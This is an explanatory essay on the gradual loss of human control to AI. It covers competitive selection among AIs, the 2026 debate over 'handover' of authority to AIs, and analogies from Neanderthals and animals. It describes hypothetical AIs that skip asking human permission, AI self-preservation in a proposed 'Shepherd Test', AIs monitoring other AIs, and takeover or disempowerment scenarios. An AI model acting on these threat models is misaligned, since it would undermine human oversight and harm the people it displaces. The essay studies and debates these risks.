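Oil-rich countries provide a partial test. Qatar's citizens pay no income tax and receive free schooling and healthcare, but they have little say over who governs them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. So a state that doesn't need its people's money may still look after them, and strong institutions can survive when the state needs its people less. Neither country tests the full argument, though, because both still depend on human officials, soldiers and oil workers.

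Culture has depended on people even more, because ideas could spread only through human minds. An idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and have almost disappeared. If AIs also write songs, tell jokes and argue about politics, an idea could keep spreading among them even if it was bad for every human who adopted it.

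People may also give up parts of culture one at a time. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a speaker whose slides were full of text that Anthropic's Claude had obviously written, and a friend who prompted Claude for a couple of days and set a world record for finishing a Pokémon game he had never played competitively. Neither man lost any rights, but Zhou says these cases gave him the same feeling as proposals to let a superintelligence arrange the universe.

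Changes in one institution could weaken resistance in the others. Rich AI-run companies could pay for lobbying, a government that depended on their taxes would have little reason to refuse them, and a public that got its news and much of its company from AIs might not object. Normally people use one institution to correct another, as when voters make a government break up a monopoly. Kulveit and colleagues fear that such correction would stop working if all the institutions changed in the same direction. They count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, even if it happens without AIs coordinating to seize power.

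The argument is theoretical, and its weakest point may be that humans would be sidelined gradually. People would have years of warning, and they would have the most power to stop the process at the start, while firms and governments still need them. But each step would also bring benefits, such as cheaper medicine or faster passport processing, so it may be hard to say which step to refuse.

### Selection among AIs

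Competition could also change which AIs exist. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection can act on non-living things, as long as individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others. AIs meet these conditions because developers make many different models, build new ones on what worked in the old, and run more copies of those that customers prefer.

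Suppose 1 per cent of the AIs working for businesses skip asking a person for permission. They earn more, so their owners run more copies, and their number relative to the other AIs grows by 10 per cent a month. They would be about half of all such AIs after four years and about 99 per cent after eight. None of the AIs has to want power or even know that it is competing.

Hendrycks also doubts that AIs would help people for the reasons animals help each other. Animals often help their relatives and those who can return the favour, but an AI's closest relatives would be other AIs, and humans might have little to offer it. He recommends designing AIs' motives carefully, limiting what they may do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

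Human Progress replies that people direct this selection as dog breeders do, which is only partly reassuring. Breeders tend to get the traits they select for, such as speed in greyhounds. A company that chose its AIs by profit would also be directing their evolution, and it might unintentionally select against AIs that ask permission.

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks further into the future and asks whether AIs or people with good values could compete with rivals that care only about expanding. Good values usually involve spending something on others, and even a small expense can add up. For example, three groups might each start with 100 units of wealth and be able to grow by 10 per cent a year. The first spends nothing on humans. The second gives them 1 per cent of its wealth each year, so it grows by 9 per cent. The third gives them a fixed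 1 unit a year.

| Year | Spends nothing on humans | Spends 1% of its wealth | Spends 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 109 | 109 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 7,436 | 10,575 |
| 100 | 1,378,061 | 552,904 | 1,240,265 |

After a century, the group that spends nothing would be about 2.5 times as rich as the group that gives away 1 per cent, and after five centuries about 96 times as rich. The generous group would still become more than 5,500 times richer in the first century. Its humans would be in danger only if relative wealth mattered, for instance because the richer group could outbid it for land or defeat it in a war.

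The group that spends a fixed amount does much better. In the first year it spends as much as the group that gives away 1 per cent, but its wealth never falls below about 90 per cent of the leader's. Keeping a fixed number of people alive and well would be an expense of this kind, and a rich enough population of AIs would barely notice it. Humans would get less, though, because in the hundredth year the group that gives away 1 per cent spends about 5,000 units on them, while the group with the fixed expense still spends 1.

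The fixed amount of resources needed to protect people becomes a small share of the total only if the economy can keep growing. If people needed a tenth of the Earth's land and AIs could not expand beyond the Earth, protecting people would take a tenth of the land however rich the AIs became. Greenblatt's estimate of a billionth applies to AIs that will spread across the universe. Until they do, the share could be large enough to matter in a close contest.

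Keeping humans in charge puts AIs at a growing disadvantage, while the resources needed to keep humans alive stay fixed. The battery manager delays every decision, and the loss from each day's delay grows as the AIs speed up. Competition therefore threatens human authority much more than human survival. A group of AIs could feed and house everyone using almost none of its resources and still fall behind if it had to ask them before acting.

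Another reply is that AIs with good values could grow as fast as everyone else and spend their wealth on humans after the competition was over. Paul Christiano has called a more general version of this idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, if a ruthless group can gain influence with some strategy, an equally powerful group with better values can use it too. But humans would still need air and food in the meantime, and they would have to trust that the AIs' values would not change.

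AIs could also agree not to compete over how much they give humans. If every group gave 1 per cent, for example, none would fall behind. Powerful AIs might be better than governments at making such agreements, perhaps because they could inspect one another's code. But the agreement would need an enforcer strong enough to stop any newcomer from breaking it, and if humans did not control the enforcer, they would still depend on it. Some participants in the 2026 dispute over handover accept that conclusion and argue that humans should choose the enforcer carefully.

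### Whether people expect a handover

In late 2026, writers began to use the word "handoverism" for the view that humans should let AIs direct their future. It is easy to confuse with the prediction that humans will do so. Teslo reports that a man building AI at one of the large companies told her AI rule was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. He still thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

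Ball uses "silent consensus" for the belief that people will inevitably lose their primacy, or at least that nobody can describe a convincing alternative. Some who hold it think the outcome would be good, and others are resigned to it. Ball despises the idea and says he could not look his baby son in the eye if he gave in to it. But he accepts that the belief became common for a reason. Most accounts of how humans could stay in control assume that AI is a mere tool with no real understanding, and he thinks they depend on denying what AI can do.

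Nobody has good figures on how many people support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community does, with a higher share inside the AI companies. He adds that the view is extremely unpopular with the public. Teslo's estimate is her impression of a community she had only just joined, and it is about how many people want handover, not how many expect it.

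Expert agreement would also be weak evidence that a handover was coming. Teslo notes that being close to a technology doesn't make someone especially good at predicting its effects on society. But belief in a handover could help bring one about, because a manager who is sure that every competitor will soon let AIs run everything has a reason to do it first.

Elon Musk's remarks show how hard it can be to tell a forecast from an endorsement. He has repeated his claim that people will be "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, which NDTV Profit reads as a warning. Teslo thinks Musk has accepted being replaced, because Musk has also called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for humanity as "bootloader".

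### Alexander's five forms of AI rule

Scott Alexander, a writer with a large following in Silicon Valley, gives the fullest defence of handover in *Against Against Handover*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He distinguishes handover from succession, which he regards as very bad. Supporters of handover put human interests first but think that well-designed AIs in control might serve those interests best.

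Alexander regards the state as a service provider that supplies order, coordination and redistribution. He argues that people will let robots collect rubbish if robots do it more safely, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. Unlike a rubbish company, however, a superintelligent government might be impossible for people to replace, as Sparrow warned. Alexander's case is therefore strongest for forms of AI rule that leave people some way to change their minds. He describes five forms, from the weakest to the strongest.

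Under **Kemalist AI**, humans keep their elections and parliaments, and AI soldiers refuse to help anyone overthrow the government. Alexander argues that would-be tyrants in a democracy fail today because they need workers and soldiers, who believe in democracy and would turn on them. AIs could replace both. If a president commanded an AI army, he could stage a coup whenever he liked. If three officials had to approve every order, they could share power among themselves. Voters could in theory approve each order with private digital keys, but Alexander doubts that anyone would set this up. He would rather have AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself and to no person or group.

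He says this differs from today's dependence on human soldiers only in being more final. But human soldiers each have their own conscience, while a million copies of one model might all make the same mistake. The name recalls Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army saw itself as the guardian of his republic and more than once removed an elected government. Guardians of a constitution have to decide when someone is violating it, and they can be wrong.

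**President Claude.** Alexander imagines that a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president, and that a perfectly aligned Claude 10 stands in 2028 against four leading American politicians. It cannot lie, has no selfish goals, asks for advice when it should, and agrees with the reader more closely than any of the politicians do. He asks whether the reader would vote for it, and suspects that most people would rather look for a hidden flaw than answer. They have some reason to look, since voters could not check that the AI matched his description. But if it did match, it would leave office if it lost the next election, and the voters would remain in charge in the ordinary sense.

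In the **Parliament of Angels**, each citizen trains a personal AI on their political views, perhaps with essays or a questionnaire. The AIs then spend thousands of hours negotiating laws, and citizens can override their own AI and vote directly. This could solve a problem with referendums, which is that voters may miss provisions buried in the text. Alexander jokes about an "End Homelessness Act" that gives one cent to the homeless and, far down the page, $10 billion to whoever drafted it. An AI would read the whole act before voting. Citizens would formally keep the final say, but a person who overrode an adviser that was nearly always right might feel like the battery manager.

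Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists the night watchman as the fourth form, named after the night-watchman state in political philosophy, which protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. Parekh, who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, rejects the whole approach of putting one or two AIs in control and wants billions of AIs working for eight billion people. But if those AIs competed on their owners' behalf, each owner would have the same reason as the battery firm to stop checking what their AIs did.

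In the **God** version, people build an AI of godlike ability, become convinced it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo understands Alexander to favour this version. It is the only one of the five in which people clearly give up authority by design.

Teslo's objections apply mainly to this last form. She doubts that people could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. She also asks what democracy would mean if humans no longer decided civilisation's direction, and how most of humanity would consent to the change. Alexander's weaker forms partly address these objections, because voters could adopt a President Claude by amending the constitution and dismiss it at an election. But the people of one country cannot consent for the rest of the world.

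Ball objects to handover even if AIs would govern better. He argues that citizens keep their standing when a neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why they should lose it to a machine. He bases human primacy on history, since humans built civilisation and discovered ethics and law. He allows that AIs are in some sense heirs to that history too, because they have read nearly all of the written record. His point about the neighbour is stronger, because it would still hold if AIs had written half of that record.

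### What Amodei denied

On 25 November 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that support for handover was common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Safak's summary, some employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei believed that humans would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios also described a company slide, made public through a lawsuit, which called Anthropic's vision for a better world a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts it went through full corporate approval.

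Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. In the full text, which NDTV Profit printed, he says people have defended autocracy since ancient times by claiming it makes faster and better decisions. He would not give up legitimacy or self-determination for such decisions even if the claim were true, and he thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. An Anthropic spokesperson added that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

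Rival executives had already spoken against handing society over to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said earlier in the month that he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with such a handover. Amodei accused some chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. All three men had a commercial interest, and Anthropic had gone public the week before. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of Axios's follow-up, reports that the shares fell below their initial price that Wednesday.

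Amodei distinguishes between governing the world, which he wants to leave to people, and specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He has mixed views on automating the tasks. He would consider limits where automation destroys jobs too quickly, and he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision. But Kulveit and Ball are worried about the tasks. A society could never let an AI govern and still automate so many jobs in its firms, ministries and armies that its elected leaders had few real decisions left to make.

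He has said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary to defend democracy, although he also points out that Anthropic refused, at some risk to itself, to let anyone use its existing models for them. If a democracy had to remove human control from its weapons because its enemies had done so, it would give up some human authority, whatever its leaders believed about handing power to AI.

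Williams doesn't accept the denial, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects instead that nobody voted on whether to build the technology. It also quotes Amodei saying in February that legislatures might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't arrange this now because "the legislative process is so slow". That remark is hard to reconcile with his refusal to trade legitimacy for efficiency. Mowshowitz, however, confirms that the denial matches every other public statement by Amodei that he knows of. He also says that Axios's phrase "top AI executives" largely refers to a line that OpenAI often puts out.

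### Whether anyone has another plan

Opposing handover is easier than saying how to avoid it. In his December essay, Mowshowitz says most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want handover, but have no better solution. As he sees it, they talk about doing something democratic and hope that people will work out the details later with the help of wiser AIs. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. Two weeks earlier, in *AI #195*, he had invited any AI company with a better plan to tell him about it.

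The most developed alternative Mowshowitz discusses comes from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs. Aligned AIs would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that this will fail on the present path. Mowshowitz adds that it would require a cap on the rate of AI progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. The proposal faces the same difficulty as the agreement to spend 1 per cent on humans, because anyone who ignored the cap would gain an advantage over everyone who kept to it.

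Governments might enforce a cap. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It was released on 9 July 2026 with the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of" (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*). The delay would give people ten more years to test AIs and decide what authority to keep. But Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover that anyone has written. If she is right, even some of the people who most want to slow AI down expect humans to give up control eventually, and disagree with others mainly about how carefully to do it.

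Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, makes a more modest proposal. It wants governments to require reports on how much of the important work people have already automated. Such reports wouldn't stop a handover, but they could alert a legislature to one while legislators still had the power to object. Some people in the industry told Teslo they wanted an outside force to stop them, because they felt unable to stop by themselves.

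## What humans did to other hominins and other animals

Writers on both sides of the dispute appeal to what humans did to other species, both close relatives and very distant ones, while becoming the most capable animals on Earth. The Neanderthals may be the nearest thing to a test case for whether competition can push out the weaker side without anyone intending it.

### Meeting the Neanderthals

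Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. They made sophisticated tools, buried their dead and may have made art, according to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*. Modern humans reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) puts the overlap between the two groups at 5,000 years or more, about 200 generations.

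Neanderthals and modern humans had children together. Inherited stretches of DNA break into shorter pieces with each generation, so the length of the Neanderthal pieces in a genome shows roughly how long ago the Neanderthal ancestor lived. Sümer and colleagues used bones from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia to date the interbreeding that left traces in all non-Africans to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. Iasi, Chintalapati and colleagues compared more than 300 ancient and present-day genomes in *Neanderthal ancestry through time* (2024). They found that the interbreeding began about 50,000 years ago and lasted about 7,000 years, according to the Max Planck Society's *New timeline for Neandertal gene flow event* (2024).

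Most people with ancestors from outside Africa get 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, according to the Max Planck Society, or 2 to 3 per cent, according to Sümer and colleagues. Some of this DNA affects immunity, skin colour and metabolism, and probably helped people settle in new places. But large regions of the human genome contain no Neanderthal DNA. Natural selection seems to have removed it from these regions soon after the interbreeding, probably because it was harmful.

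Researchers know much less about the Denisovans, an Asian sister group of the Neanderthals that geneticists discovered only in 2010, from a finger bone in a Siberian cave. They contributed a few per cent of the ancestry of people in New Guinea, and gave Tibetans a version of a gene that helps them live at high altitude. A rib from a cave on the Tibetan plateau suggests that some Denisovans were still alive between 48,000 and 32,000 years ago, when modern humans were spreading across Asia. Nobody knows how the last of them died. But modern humans can't be to blame for the extinction of every other hominin. The latest known bones of *Homo erectus*, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old, older than any firm evidence of modern humans there.

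### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) sort explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance into four groups: small populations, a changing environment, competition with modern humans, and absorption through interbreeding. More than one could be true. What the case suggests about AI depends on which mattered most, because humans now number more than eight billion, so small population size does not threaten them.

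**Climate.** Europe's climate swung sharply in the Neanderthals' last millennia, but they had survived bad periods before. *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the part of the region with a climate that suited them was small when they disappeared, but had been about as small roughly 153,000 and 270,000 years ago.

**Small populations.** In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) tested whether Neanderthals could have died out without any involvement from modern humans. Estimates of the total Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 70,000. The researchers used birth and death rates from modern hunter-gatherers and similar populations, so their model did not assume Neanderthals were inferior. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 people over 10,000 years,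 running each setting ten times.

Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50. The *Allee effect*, in which a sparse population has fewer births because people struggle to find mates and helpers, was much more dangerous. In a simplified form, the share of women who give birth in a year is

E = p₀ × N / (N + A)

where *p₀* is the share who would give birth if numbers were no obstacle, *N* is the size of the population and *A* is the strength of the effect. Vaesen and colleagues set *p₀* at 0.33, or one birth every three years. With *N* at 1,000 and *A* at 301, the share falls to about 0.25, or one birth every four years, and all ten simulated populations died out. Gaps of four years are common among living hunter-gatherers, so the Neanderthals would not have needed unusually bad luck.

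*Living on the edge*, another demographic model from 2019, is also sensitive to small changes. In the model, the Neanderthals die out in under 2,000 years if survival among the youngest children falls by less than 1.5 per cent, and in 10,000 years if it falls by 0.4 per cent.

These models show that small population size could have been enough to cause the Neanderthals' extinction, but they don't explain its timing. Neanderthals lasted for about 390,000 years and vanished within about 7,000 years of modern humans' arrival in north-western Europe. If they had been equally likely to vanish at any time, the chance of it happening in those 7,000 years would have been less than 2 per cent. Vaesen and colleagues accept that modern humans may have sped up the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another.

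Early modern humans also lived in small groups. Sümer and colleagues estimate that the population at Ranis and Zlatý kůň had an effective size (roughly, the number of people having children) of about 300, and it left no descendants among later people. Other modern humans came after them, but when a group of Neanderthals died out, fewer and fewer others were left to replace it.

The genetic evidence on the Neanderthals' condition is mixed. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) studied DNA from 27 individuals who lived in Belgium and France in the last millennia before the extinction, and found no sign of recent inbreeding and no build-up of harmful mutations over time. "This population in Belgium and France does not seem to be dying out," one of the researchers, Benjamin Peter, told Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction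 mystery just got even stranger*. But another team found that nearly all late European Neanderthals descended from a single maternal line that spread from south-western France after about 65,000 years ago. The team's senior author, Cosimo Posth, says in Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* that the resulting lack of diversity might have made them less able to survive disruption. Both findings could be right, since a population can have little diversity for thousands of years without getting sicker.

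In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, Timmermann (2020) simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across a changing map of climate and vegetation. Abrupt climate changes mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the overall extinction. He could reproduce the extinction realistically only by making modern humans considerably better at competing for scarce food. In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, he calls the Neanderthals' disappearance "the first major extinction caused by our own species".

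A newer model supports his view of climate but not his view that modern humans needed better skills. Marco Vidal-Cordasco of the University of Cantabria and two colleagues, who published it in November 2026, used past climates and animal populations to estimate how many people each part of Europe could feed between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago. They ran 15,520 simulations (Anthropology.net, *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction*, 2026). Climate change alone often emptied a region of Neanderthals but wiped them out completely in less than 2 per cent of runs, according to Discover Magazine's *Climate Change Alone Can't Fully Explain Neanderthal Extinction*. The risk rose sharply once modern humans became numerous.

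Infobae's *Cómo el Homo sapiens habría sellado el destino de los neandertales* (2026) explains how this worked in the model. Neanderthals retreated when the climate worsened, as they always had, but when it improved they could not return because modern humans were living on the land they had left. Bands that kept in touch with others outlasted isolated ones. Modern humans did not need to fight or have better technology for this to happen. The result is partly built into the model's assumptions, since newcomers who eat the same food leave less for everyone else, but the model shows how a population could lose its land without anyone driving it out.

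The anthropologist Ariane Burke reached a similar conclusion by another method. *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?* (St-Cyr-Leroux, 2026) describes how she used archaeological sites to map where each species could have lived, as ecologists do for plants and animals. She concluded that neither climate nor competition alone could explain the Neanderthals' disappearance, and that modern humans had an advantage because their territories were better connected.

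**Absorption.** In Amadei and colleagues' model, small numbers of modern humans kept joining Neanderthal groups, gradually diluting the Neanderthal DNA until almost none was left after 10,000 to 30,000 years. This could happen without either group being stronger or cleverer. As a rough illustration, if newcomers replaced 1 per cent of a group's DNA in each 25-year generation, the Neanderthal share after 10,000 years, or 400 generations, would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent.

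At that rate, a Neanderthal born only 1,000 years after the process began would have been about one-third modern human. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues count 16 Neanderthals with usable nuclear DNA from roughly the species' last 10,000 years, and none had a recent modern human ancestor. By contrast, all 13 modern humans from before 40,000 years ago whose genomes they compare had Neanderthal ancestry. Perhaps modern humans usually raised the children of mixed couples, or such children did badly among Neanderthals. Interbreeding clearly happened, but absorption of this kind is hard to defend as the main cause unless it happened in regions that geneticists haven't yet sampled.

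### Violence and intent

There is little direct evidence that modern humans killed Neanderthals. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* notes that nobody has substantiated the idea of direct confrontations between them. Some researchers attribute a rib wound in a Neanderthal man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq to a thrown spear, which may mean a modern human threw it, but this is a single case and the cause of the wound is uncertain.

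At Goyet in Belgium, somebody butchered and ate at least six Neanderthals. Those that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues could study were unrelated women or girls and young boys, and chemical traces in their bones suggest that they came from elsewhere. This looks like an attack on outsiders, but the DNA can't show who the attackers were. Dated bone tools suggest that modern humans and Neanderthals never overlapped in that part of Belgium. If so, the attackers were probably other Neanderthals.

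*Living on the edge* argues that Neanderthals lived too far apart for violence to have wiped them out everywhere, though it might have done so locally. In the paper's model, however, the whole population collapses suddenly if adult survival falls by 10 per cent, so the argument depends on how often Neanderthals and modern humans met.

Even if humans killed many Neanderthals, probably no one meant to end the species. A band that drove Neanderthals out of a valley could not have known that they were among the last in the world. An AI population would know how many humans were left, so it could not exterminate them unknowingly, but it could still do so through neglect.

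### Large animals and human arrival

Humans have had a much clearer effect on other animals. In a 2024 review, Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues counted at least 161 large mammal species that have gone extinct in the past 50,000 years. Of the 57 species of plant-eating mammals that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 are left.

Australia and the Americas, where people arrived late, lost the largest share of their big animals, while Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, lost the smallest. In the Americas, the losses came around the end of the last ice age, so some researchers blame the climate for part of them. Climate is a poor explanation for the losses in New Zealand, where all nine species of moa, giant flightless birds, vanished within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlements.

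The hunters may not have noticed that they were driving animals to extinction. Big animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can wipe them out. If a herd of 10,000 could grow by 2 per cent a year but hunters killed 3 per cent, it would shrink by 1 per cent a year and die out after about nine centuries. Someone who hunted it for 30 years would see it shrink by only about a quarter.

Later extinctions were sometimes much faster. In 1741, sailors shipwrecked in the North Pacific came across Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes. Fur hunters had eaten the last of them by about 1768. The hunters killed the animals because they were good to eat and too slow to escape, not out of hostility or any plan to wipe them out.

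### Livestock and wild animals today

Humans have not left a world with few mammals in it. They have filled it with the ones they use. Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated the total weight of the world's mammals in 2023:

| Mammals | Total weight, in millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| Wild land mammals | 20 |

Livestock therefore outweigh wild land mammals by about 30 to 1. The team's later work suggests that in about 1850 wild mammals still weighed roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals combined.

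People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for meat every year, including more than 70 billion chickens, and catch roughly one to two trillion wild fish. A chicken raised for meat typically lives for about six weeks, often in a shed with thousands of others. Chickens are the most numerous birds in history, which shows that population size alone is a poor measure of how well a species is doing.

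Humans' closest living relatives have done badly, and gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans together probably number fewer than a million in the wild. Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015, to hunting as well as logging and plantations. Few of the people who bought the palm oil or timber wished the orangutans harm. The gorilla problem draws on this side of the record.

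### Horses and engines

Working horses are the usual example of animals that machines made redundant. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s, roughly one for every four people. Cars, lorries and tractors then took over their work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite this decline under the heading *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* in their book's online supplement. They put it at more than 80 per cent and say a similar fall in the human population would be the worst event in history. Some horses survived because they were still useful or because people loved them, but Yudkowsky and Soares think fewer would be left if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride.

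They also describe a massive rise in deaths. Owners did send many horses to slaughter, some of them for pet food, but the population could have fallen this far if they had only bred fewer foals. A horse lives for about 20 years, so nearly the whole population would be gone 20 years after breeding stopped, and the American decline took about twice that long. Humanity could also shrink through fewer births, without anyone dying early, but people, unlike horses, decide for themselves how many children to have.

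The US horse population has also partly recovered. The American Horse Council counted more than 6.5 million horses in 2023, most of them kept for riding, racing and companionship. As Americans grew richer, more of them could afford horses they didn't need for work. This supports the hope that a rich AI population with some affection for humans would keep many of them, though it would presumably keep the kinds of humans it liked, as horse owners do with horses.

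### Animals that people saved

Mountain gorillas live in two small areas of forest in Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Around 1981, only about 250 gorillas were left in the larger area. Counts between 2015 and 2018 found 1,063 across both areas. Rangers patrol the forest and remove snares, and vets treat sick and injured gorillas. Tourists pay up to $1,500 each to spend an hour with them, and some of that money goes to nearby villages.

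Mountain gorillas were lucky that people find them appealing, that they need only about 800 square kilometres of forest, and that people make money from them while they are alive. Western lowland gorillas are nearly as appealing and far more numerous, with about 360,000 in 2013, but they live across a huge area that is much harder to guard. Their numbers were then falling by almost 3 per cent a year.

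Whales recovered after people stopped hunting them. Whalers killed nearly three million in the twentieth century. The western South Atlantic had only about 450 humpbacks in the 1950s, but by 2019 it had about 25,000, close to the number before whaling. An international ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. By then, people had long been using kerosene and electricity instead of whale oil for lighting, and could make margarine from plants, so most countries gave up little by agreeing.

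The North Atlantic right whale shows the limits of such a ban. It has had legal protection from hunters since 1935, but there are still fewer than 400. Ships hit the whales, and fishing ropes entangle and kill them. Protecting them properly would mean slower ships and changes to the lobster industry, and people have been much less willing to accept this than to give up whale oil.

### What decided the animals' fate

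The cases can be sorted by what mattered most in each:

| Animals | What mattered most | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens | Usefulness as food | Enormous numbers with short, often miserable lives |
| American working horses | Usefulness, until engines replaced them | A fall of nearly 90 per cent |
| Riding horses and pet dogs | Affection | Many survive, and owners control their breeding |
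| Moas and sea cows | Usefulness as food, with no limit on hunting | Extinction |
| Orangutans | Competition for land, along with hunting | A steep decline |
| Mountain gorillas | Affection, and protection that partly paid for itself | A slow recovery |
| Humpback whales | Loss of usefulness, followed by law | A strong recovery in many places |
| North Atlantic right whales | The cost of preventing accidents | Survival in very small numbers |

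Horses fared worse when people stopped needing them, because people had kept them alive for their work. Whales fared better, because people had killed them for materials. Similarly, if AIs wanted people's work, better machines would make people less safe, as with Thompson's self-interested ruler. If AIs wanted people's land or the atoms in their bodies, an easier source of either would make people safer.

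Laws protected animals mainly where some people already cared about them and protection did not require giving up too much. They also made that protection more dependable, because a fisherman who disliked whales still had to leave them alone. But humans wrote and enforced all these laws, and animals could not vote for them, sue under them or stop a later government from repealing them.

None of the protected species was ever in charge. Humans drew the boundaries of the gorillas' parks and decided how many tourists to let in. Even people who campaign for animals' freedom usually have to choose what form it takes. In 2022 lawyers for Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, asked New York's highest court to release her to a sanctuary. The court refused by five votes to two. A sanctuary would have given Happy more space and probably a better life, but people would still have chosen where she lived.

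Much of this may reflect animals' limitations. A gorilla cannot understand voting, so excluding it from government is no insult. Humans can state their wishes and argue about laws, and an AI that cared about humans could take those wishes seriously. The animal cases are therefore better evidence of how a dominant species treats those in its care than of whether it would let a species capable of politics govern itself.

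In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose a "Shepherd Test" for AIs based on this mixture of care and exploitation. It would score how far an AI looks after weaker agents, controls them, uses them for its own ends and protects itself. In one example, a household robot lives with a cleaning robot, a faulty toy and a simulated pet that needs charging. Nobody tells the household robot how to treat them, and it earns rewards only for how well the home runs. The robot might help the toy or leave it broken, and should be able to explain its choice.

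The proposal is conceptual and has no results yet. To pass, an AI needs high scores for control, for using others and for self-preservation, but only a moderate score for care. Bouneffouf and colleagues say that an AI that passed would avoid domesticating humans. But an AI that treated humans exactly as farmers treat sheep might also pass, so developers would presumably prefer an AI that failed.

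### Why humans might do better than the animals did

Other animals had no part in making humans. If gorillas had designed the human brain, trained it for years on gorilla behaviour and kept only the versions that were kind to gorillas, they might be in a very different position today. Humans can do something like this with AIs, which also learn from human writing and can discuss what people want. Humans could also decide not to build them, a choice the Neanderthals did not have about modern humans.

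How much this helps depends on how well the shaping works. Human Progress points out that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and cry out in distress after thousands of years of breeding for docility. It contrasts them with a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten. The essay argues that AIs should be that submissive, but no breeder has produced such an animal. Developers can change an AI much faster than breeders can change a cow, but they can also make mistakes much faster.

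Humans also differ from the animals they hunted in ways that don't depend on AI developers. They can foresee the danger, organise against it and bargain with AIs.

### Why humans might do worse

Human kindness to animals comes partly from instincts that AIs may lack. People are mammals who raise helpless young, and they respond to large eyes, cries of pain and playful behaviour in other species. Pandas and gorillas benefit from this far more than frogs do. An AI trained on human writing might pick up the same sympathies, or it might learn only to describe them.

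Humans also need other species. People protect forests and insects partly because they depend on clean water and pollination, and they would die if they destroyed too much of the living world. AIs running on solar panels would have no such reason to keep the air breathable.

Many animals survive because humans can't get rid of them. People have tried for centuries to wipe out rats but have succeeded only on some islands and in a few other places. Other species survive because they live in deserts or deep water that nobody has found a use for. A far more capable AI population could reach and use places that humans can't, so humans could not count on being as hard to remove as rats.

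Change might also come faster with AI. Even if Neanderthals were losing ground to modern humans for as long as the two overlapped, they had thousands of years to adapt. Machines replaced American workhorses within a few decades. AIs that worked many times faster than people could change the world more in one human lifetime than farming did in ten thousand years.

### Wealth, concern and factory farms

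Some people hope AIs would become kinder as they became richer, because humans did. Britain passed one of the first national laws against cruelty to livestock in 1822. Rich countries now spend large sums on nature reserves, and the European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012.

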